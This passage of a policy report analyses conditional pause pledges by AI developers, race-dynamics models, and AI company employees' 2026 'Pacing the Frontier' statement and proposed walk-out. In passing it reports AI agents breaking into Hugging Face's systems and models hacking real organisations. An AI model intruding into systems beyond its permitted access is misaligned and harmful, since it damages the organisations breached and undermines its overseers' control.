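| Anthropic in the lead | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay as needed until it can do so or loses its lead |
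| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction in risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| General upleveling | One competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

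The two promises that could force a delay apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research, and looks set to accelerate further. In July Anthropic clarified that a model does not qualify if AI tools are only keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

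Suppose Anthropic has such a model and five competitors are close behind, four with excellent safeguards and one with poor ones. Anthropic has not promised to delay in this situation, which is one of the most likely, because it does not have a clear lead and its competitors do not all have strong safety measures. It says it would strongly consider pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover. If the fifth competitor's safeguards became strong, the promise to delay would immediately apply.

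The duty to copy a better safeguard, by contrast, applies if even one competitor has one. The critical mass in the appendix is therefore one competitor for easy improvements, and all competitors for the more burdensome step of waiting until Anthropic is as careful as they are.

The promise for when Anthropic is ahead also lasts only until its rivals catch up. If its lead is three months and the necessary safeguards take six, the promise covers only the first three. Under the appendix, only competitors that have a highly capable model or soon will count. That is sensible, because companies far behind can't take over the market while Anthropic waits. Any Chinese developer that got close enough would be included.

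### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework kept strong safeguards as the default but allowed the company to lower its requirements if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards for the same kind of risk. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

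OpenAI's clause is close to Anthropic's 2024 escape clause but has more conditions. A single careless rival is enough to trigger it. The requirement to stay more protective than that rival may demand very little. If the rival's safeguards stopped only 20% of attacks, a company whose own safeguards stop 90% could let that fall to 30%. The required judgement about overall risk is a stronger restraint, but OpenAI makes that judgement itself.

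Google DeepMind took a position closer to Anthropic's present one a year before Anthropic did. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described certain safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because it said they would protect society only if all the relevant developers used them. It said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but did not specify how many would have to.

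### What a condition on every rival implies

Suppose six companies each promise to hold back dangerous models if the other five do. If none is holding back, no company has to act, and one that held back alone would fall behind. If all six are holding back, a company that resumed would free the other five from their promises and restart the race, so each will keep holding back as long as it prefers general restraint to the race. Both situations are therefore stable, and the promises alone don't move the companies from one to the other.

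Companies with separate policies have no common start date for their obligations, so each could be sincerely waiting for the others. An agreement that requires every party to join, as in the ten-party game, solves this problem by setting a time when all the obligations begin.

A single company that expects to win the race, or doesn't believe in the danger, can also keep the other five racing by refusing to make the promise. The first five promises then restrain no one, but they make it clear which company is holding out, so customers or governments can put pressure on it.

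Even companies that are willing to hold back need to know that the others are keeping their word. Suppose a company's five rivals are all holding back, and the company has an independent 90% chance of verifying this for each one. Its chance of verifying all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the chance for each is 80%, the chance for all five is about 33%.

| Chance of verifying each rival | All five verified | At least four of five verified |
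|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 98% |
| 90% | 59% | 92% |
| 80% | 33% | 74% |

To be 90% sure of verifying all five, a company would need about a 98% chance of verifying each one. Requiring only four makes the condition much easier to meet, but it lets one developer continue without restraint. That may be tolerable if that developer is far behind, but much less so if it is the market leader.

The assumption of independence may be too pessimistic. If the same outside organisation had staff inside all five companies, its methods might work everywhere or fail everywhere, and the chance of verifying all five would be closer to 90%. But companies differ in how much they let outsiders see. If the chance of verification is 95% for each of four rivals and 30% for the fifth, the chance of verifying all five is 24%, and better inspection of the first four can't raise it above 30%.

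The speed of detection also matters. If leading companies are only a few months apart and it takes three months to discover that one has secretly resumed development, that company may have a decisive lead by the time the others respond.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a partial remedy in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He called on developers to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to their offices and systems, as bank supervisors have in some countries. He described this access as the key step towards making any promise to slow down verifiable. Anthropic committed to providing it without waiting for other developers.

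He also asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that competitors could discuss safety. Antitrust law limited how far chemical companies could punish one another under Responsible Care, and it makes even talks about a joint slowdown risky. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, noted that European companies cannot apply for such an exemption, because the EU abolished individual ones in 2004.

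A government could remove most of these difficulties by imposing the same rule on everyone at once. According to Fortune (2026), people at the leading companies wanted this in July, along with a way to confirm that a slowdown was happening. More than a thousand of their employees had just signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the pressure on each company not to slow down alone.

### A demand for conditional promises to pause

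In March 2026 a group called Stop the AI Race planned rallies outside the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. SFist (2026) reported that the group's one demand was for each chief executive to publicly commit to pausing frontier AI development "if every other lab does the same".

The wording can be read in two ways. If "the same" means making the commitment, the pause begins once the last company has promised. If it means pausing, every company could promise and then wait for the others to pause first. Organisers could avoid this by naming the companies and setting a date for all of them to pause.

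A company that promises to pause if every other company makes the same promise has no obligation to pause until they all do. Refusing therefore suggests that a company would rather keep going even if everyone else stopped, or that it doubts anyone could verify a pause. Accepting is weaker evidence that a company is willing to pause, because a company that feels sure a rival will refuse can make the promise without expecting to have to keep it.

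The group's event page said that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, had already said he would be open to a conditional pause. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate for a pause, to give regulation and society time to catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes Robert Wright's newsletter. He then described his old hope that developers would collaborate scientifically as they approached human-level AI.

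"Open to" is a fair description of this answer, but Hassabis was answering a hypothetical question that assumed the hardest condition had already been met. He said only that he would probably advocate a pause, and he didn't commit Google to one.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Slashdot in *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Siddiqui (2026) wrote in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, but that agreement might be difficult. The next day, Altman hinted at a safety pact between companies in an interview with Fortune (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*).

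Being open to slowing down together is a weaker commitment than promising to pause if everyone else does. Within days, Altman said that pacing is not stopping, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman*, which also reports that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress. Amodei (2026) rejected a pause more firmly in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

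Companies may accept a slowdown more readily than a pause, but a slowdown is harder to write into a conditional promise. Outsiders can at least define a pause as no new training runs above a certain size. A slowdown requires agreement on how to measure progress and where to set the limit. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had taken employees through three proposals the industry had discussed. The article predicted that getting all the frontier developers to agree on one would be hard.

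### Steps that companies took alone

In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a general belief among developers that no single company could risk slowing down alone. OpenAI has since partly contradicted this by pausing parts of its frontier model development after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported.

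Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

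A company can therefore tolerate some delay without any assurance from its rivals, though we can't infer much from a six-week delay about whether Anthropic would wait six months. Anthropic might also have wanted better security before training the model even without its public promises, so the delay isn't clear evidence of what those promises achieved.

Unilateral steps can also spread. Within a day of Amodei's essay, Altman said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators, though neither company had made its promise conditional on the other's. Amodei attributes this sort of imitation to competition for staff. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

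In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that by competing at the frontier to pull others towards better practices, Anthropic also induces them to build more powerful AI faster. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff, partly because a company can still set an example from second place. He adds that recruits may name a practice because they think it will help them get the job, which would mislead other companies about how important the practice is.

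Both could be right, because the steps differ in cost. Giving evaluators desks and laptops costs little and may help a company recruit. A long delay could lose it customers, and better recruiting would not make up for that. One company's example alone is therefore more likely to persuade others to host evaluators than to accept a long delay.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of care, s, between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

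The other factor is enmity, e, which measures how much teams mind losing to a rival. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. When e is 1, a team minds a rival's safe victory as much as a disaster.

When none of n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a care level of s = μ/(ne), capped at 1 (full care). With five teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each takes 20% of full care, and the chance of disaster is 80%. With two teams, it would be 50%. If e is 0.2 or less, all five teams take full care without any pledge, because it matters little to them which team wins.

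Armstrong and colleagues didn't include pledges, but one can add them. Suppose some of the five teams promise full care and keep their word whatever the rest do, while the others choose the level of care that serves them best. In the table, μ and e stay at 1, so a team's payoff is just its chance of winning safely.

| Teams that promise full care | Care taken by each other team | Chance of disaster | Payoff to each signer | Payoff to each other team |
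|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 80.0% | n/a | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 75.0% | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 66.5% | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 49.7% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 23.3% | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 5 | n/a | 0% | 0.20 | n/a |

The first promise lowers the risk by five percentage points, the fourth by about 26 and the last by about 23. The value of an extra signer therefore mostly rises as more teams sign, and it doesn't jump at the end. Part of the reason is that teams outside the pledge become more careful too, since they need to cut fewer corners to beat rivals that have slowed down.

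At least four teams must sign together for the signers to gain, a minimum Schelling called k. Each of the four then gets 0.10, compared with 0.04 in an unrestrained race. But the agreement isn't stable, because any one of them would get 0.21 by leaving. The fifth team would lose by joining, because it would go from 0.36 to 0.20.

A promise that binds only if all five teams make it changes the last team's choice. If that team refuses, everyone goes back to racing and it gets 0.04, so it does better to sign and get 0.20. The drawback is that the first four promises achieve nothing until the fifth takes the risk from 80% to zero. With unconditional promises, the benefits would grow steadily as more teams signed.

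Imperfect verification can reverse the ranking. If each of the five companies has a 90% chance of showing that it is keeping its promise, the condition holds 59% of the time. The race resumes in the other 41%, which makes the overall chance of disaster about 33%. Four unconditional promises and one holdout would lower that chance to 23%, if something could make the four companies keep their promises.

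These figures come from an example with extreme enmity, and a different e or μ would change them. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take the least risk when they don't know how capable anyone is. In the five-team example, knowing where they stand raises the risk from 80% to 83%. Evaluators who check rivals' safeguards might therefore do some harm if they also revealed who was ahead.

### Promises with penalties

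That model has no penalty for breaking a promise. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues added penalties in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022). In their model, developers choose between a safe approach, which is slower and costs more, and an unsafe one, which is faster but may end in a disaster that wipes out their gains. Over time, developers copy whichever strategies have brought the largest gains.

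In this model, penalising every unsafe developer can hold back useful innovation when the danger is small and speed is valuable. The researchers' alternative lets developers choose whether to sign a binding agreement to act safely. Other developers or an institution then punish only those that sign and break it. In a short race, this led to good outcomes for society in all the scenarios they considered.

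A rival that hasn't signed faces no penalty in this scheme and doesn't have to slow down, so the result depends on signers benefiting from one another's restraint. Because the basic race has only two developers, the model can't show whether the fourth of five signatures matters more than the third. It does suggest that a voluntary promise can work without covering everyone, provided that breaking it carries a heavy penalty.

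Anthropic's Appendix A has no such penalty. California can fine a developer for failing to follow the safety framework that state law requires, but Williams and Freund note that Anthropic publishes a separate document to meet its legal obligations. The promises that depend on what competitors do probably fall outside the law, and Anthropic can rewrite them with its board's approval.

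## Pledges and petitions signed by AI company employees

Only a handful of companies can sign a pledge for frontier developers, but they employ thousands of people who could sign pledges of their own. Employees are more like the students in the schools Bearman and Brückner studied than companies are, because there are many of them, they see one another every day, and they can often tell which colleagues have signed. Unlike company pledges, employee pledges can also have different shares of signers at different companies, and on different teams within a company, at the same time.

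The comparison has limits. An employee who keeps a pledge to refuse certain work may lose their job, a risk that teenagers don't face in keeping a virginity pledge. AI researchers also tend to know people at rival developers because they move between companies. Tomek Korbak, for example, worked at Anthropic before he joined OpenAI. An AI company may therefore be more like a socially open school, since many of an employee's peers work elsewhere.

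### The Pacing the Frontier statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of several leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing that progress.

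The signers didn't ask any company to slow down now, and they promised nothing about their own work. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they didn't want a pause now but wanted one to be possible later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that developers had to coordinate to slow the race if humanity was to survive, but his colleague Dean Ball said he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary.

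The wording was mild enough to accommodate both men. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz judges that it was about as strong as it could be without losing signers. He also quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who complained that phrases such as "emerging risks" played down the danger of extinction. If organisers can gain signers by softening the wording, a long list of names is weak evidence of how committed each signer is.

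### How many signed, and where

A copy of the list of signatories to *Pacing the Frontier* from late on the first day has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. It shows 533 signers at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 at all other companies combined. The statement's site soon showed 1,171. The total had reached 1,273 by 30 July, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The 1,324 figure appears to be the latest exact total. By October, the number of signers at OpenAI had risen to 394, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

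About 86% of the people who had signed by 2 August were on the list by the end of the first day. Organisers must have collected many of those names in private, and nobody has published the order in which people agreed. The growth of the public list can't show whether early signers persuaded later ones.

Estimating each company's participation share is harder, because AI companies grow fast and seldom publish headcounts. The research group Epoch AI warns that a staff figure may already be months old when it is reported. Mowshowitz reproduces Andrew Trask's estimates, which are based on how many people on LinkedIn listed each company as their employer. For Anthropic, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) also gives a figure of about 5,300 employees on 30 September, taken from the company's registration filing.

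OpenAI's headcount is the least certain. In March, *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) reported that the company planned to expand. According to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*, it planned to grow from roughly 4,500 people to 8,000 by the end of the year. Steady growth from March would have brought OpenAI to about 6,100 by late July, but LinkedIn showed 10,473.

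| Company | Signers, 28 July | Headcount used | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 (LinkedIn, July) | 9.6% |
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,300 (filing, September) | 10.1% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 (LinkedIn, July) | 3.2% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 6,100 (steady growth from March) | 5.4% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 4,500 (reported in March) | 7.3% |
| Google | 191 | 10,219 (LinkedIn, DeepMind only, July) | 1.9% |

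LinkedIn probably overstates staff numbers. Its July figure for Anthropic is higher than the company's own figure two months later, even though Anthropic was hiring quickly, so the share of Anthropic's staff who had signed by July may have been slightly above 10%. Google's estimated share could be too high or too low, because some of its 191 signers work outside DeepMind, in areas such as cloud computing. Meta's 62 signers are also spread across the company, and one is a software engineer in its Reality Labs division, so dividing their number by the size of Meta's AI staff would mean little.

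On any of these headcounts, Anthropic had the largest share of staff who signed, but that share was still far below 30%. Shares within teams could be much higher. If 15 members of a 20-person safety team sign, about three-quarters of each member's closest colleagues have signed, whatever the company-wide share. Mowshowitz also noticed that the best-known researchers signed at a much higher rate than staff in general.

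### Ordinary inside the company, unusual outside it

In Bearman and Brückner's theory, a pledge works by setting the people who take it apart from others, so it should become less effective as more people take it. In a workplace, the number of signers may be a poor measure of how much signing sets someone apart, because it also matters who signed. Anthropic's chief executive and several co-founders signed the statement, and the company endorsed it. About nine in ten of its staff had not signed on the first day, but employees who did were agreeing with their chief executive. Signing there may therefore feel ordinary even though signers are a minority.

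The same signature may look unusual to friends at a company whose leaders want to move faster. OpenAI is somewhere in between. Its chief scientist signed, the company endorsed the statement, and Axios reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Mowshowitz found SpaceX, which owns xAI, conspicuously absent, so a signer there would have stood out most.

Taken at face value, the theory predicts that a promise would bind a lone signer at xAI more tightly than one of 533 signers at Anthropic. But someone willing to sign without their employer's approval is probably more determined to begin with, so researchers would face the same selection problem as in the schools.

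The theory also requires that other people know who has signed. Nearly a quarter of the signers on the 28 July list were anonymous. Their signatures could still encourage colleagues by raising the total, but the signers gained no reputation to protect.

### Signatures without a promise

The signers made no promises about their own conduct, so there is no compliance or pledge effect to measure. Dario Amodei's signature, for example, did not commit Anthropic to slowing down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's share-offering documents to mean that it won't limit the pace of frontier AI development on its own. That is compatible with the statement, whose signers stressed how hard it is for one company to slow down alone.

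A petition can still affect what people do by showing them what others think, as the poll did in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement would help create common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Staff at Google and OpenAI had a similar aim when they signed a joint letter about military uses of AI earlier in 2026. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they argued that pressure from the Department of War worked only while employees didn't know where the others stood.

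The number of signatures has not reliably predicted what such letters achieve. Nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 at OpenAI signed the joint letter, according to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*. More than 600 at Google then opposed a deal to let the Pentagon use the company's models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", Fortune (2026) reported. Google went ahead with the deal, and OpenAI agreed to a similar one. *Pacing the Frontier* had far fewer signers at Google, yet two major employers endorsed it within about a day. The most likely reason is that its signers asked the government to act, whereas those who signed the military letters asked their employers to turn down contracts.

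Large numbers may matter more to politicians. When Congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) backed the statement on 4 August, he mentioned that more than 1,300 people had signed it. He also cited recent cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had hacked real organisations, so he might have backed it even with half as many signers.

### A walk-out that depends on numbers

In May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, proposed a much more demanding pledge. Employees would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N people at each frontier developer also signed. The post left both numbers open and listed seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

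Signers could keep the promise by taking leave, walking out, or coming to work and doing only safety research. They would give their real names and prove where they worked, but organisers would keep the names secret unless the walk-out went ahead. A website would show a running total of signers for each developer, identified only as "Org. A", "Org. B" and so on, so that signers would know when the walk-out was close and could plan for it.

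Under this trigger, the outcome depends on the developer with the fewest signers. If N were 20 and everyone who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day had signed this promise instead, four of the seven developers would have passed the threshold easily. The walk-out would still not have happened, however many more people signed at Anthropic, because the other three developers had fewer than 20 signers combined.

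A fixed N, like the ten-family threshold in the parents' smartphone pledge, is also a much smaller share of a large group than of a small one. A low N is easier to reach, but the resulting walk-out may involve too few people to slow anything.

How much a walkout would slow development depends on what the remaining staff and their software can do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. If 10% of staff walked out and their agents carried on as before, the company would lose only 1.4% of its combined human and agent hours. If their agents stopped too, it would lose 10%. Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck on what agents can produce, which favours the higher figure for now. Lovely expects employees to lose their leverage once AI can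 fully automate AI research.

One reader of the proposal raised the related doubt that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author replied that companies still needed their researchers but that the chance to have a major impact might be shrinking. The reader also estimated that the developers he trusted least were two to five months behind the leader, and that a year-long stop would therefore need to include people from xAI.

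That estimate suggests the trigger could be relaxed. If the gap is at least two months, staff at the leading companies could stop for one month without being overtaken, even if nobody at the others joined. Requiring every developer to take part matters only if the pause, K, is longer than the gap.

### Why nobody has started it

The author could not lead the project and offered it to anyone who wanted to take it up. Nobody appears to have launched either the pledge or the survey that was meant to precede it. The survey would have asked employees whether they would sign any version of the pledge and, if not, what stopped them. It would probably have needed approval from a research ethics board, and therefore a university or similar partner.

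Organisers would also have to confirm, without alerting the employer, that each person worked at a frontier developer. The author saw no risk-free way to verify a work email address. Signers might lose their jobs, and those on visas such as the H-1B would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face worse penalties than dismissal.

The secrecy protects signers only until the trigger, when the organisers publish the names and each signer has to decide whether to do what they pledged. The proposal would let people withdraw if their circumstances changed, so nervous signers might drop out just as the total approached N.

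OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak and colleagues in October may have made employees more cautious, and those deciding whether to risk a walk-out probably know about it. Korbak and colleagues later wrote that their former co-workers had become afraid to speak. OpenAI defended the dismissals as a response to an alleged breach of trust, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

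The author thought even a failed pledge would be useful, because it would show that researchers were reluctant to act and so weaken the case for letting the industry regulate itself. But a pledge could also fail because people feared for their visas or had never heard of it. The survey might have distinguished between these explanations.

DeepMind staff in Britain voted to unionise in May, and some organisers discussed "research strikes", in which people would avoid work likely to improve products such as Gemini but keep making minor updates. Lovely notes that these strikes are meant to escape detection. If they did, outsiders could not tell who had taken part.

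### Data for a real test

To find out whether a promise by employees has a critical mass or a ceiling, researchers would need to know when people signed and what share of each team signed. Copies of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from successive days could give approximate signing dates, except for the many people who signed before the list became public. Some signers named their team, such as pretraining, but many gave only an employer or the title "Member of Technical Staff".

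The promise would have to concern something researchers can observe, such as not helping to train a model until outside evaluators have examined the previous one. Company records could show who had worked on a training run, if the company agreed to share them. Organisers could reduce the selection problem by inviting teams to sign in random order, so that chance decided which teams had many signers at first.

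Suppose 1,000 employees work in 40 teams of 25. In half the teams 10% sign the pledge, giving 50 signers, and in the other half 40% sign, giving 200. If about half of all employees behave as promised, the pledge effect would have to differ by roughly 17 percentage points between the two sets of teams to be distinguishable from chance. Such a study could miss a modest ceiling, but it would have 200 signers in teams where more than 30% signed, whereas Bearman and Brückner had to rely on 85 pledgers in closed schools.
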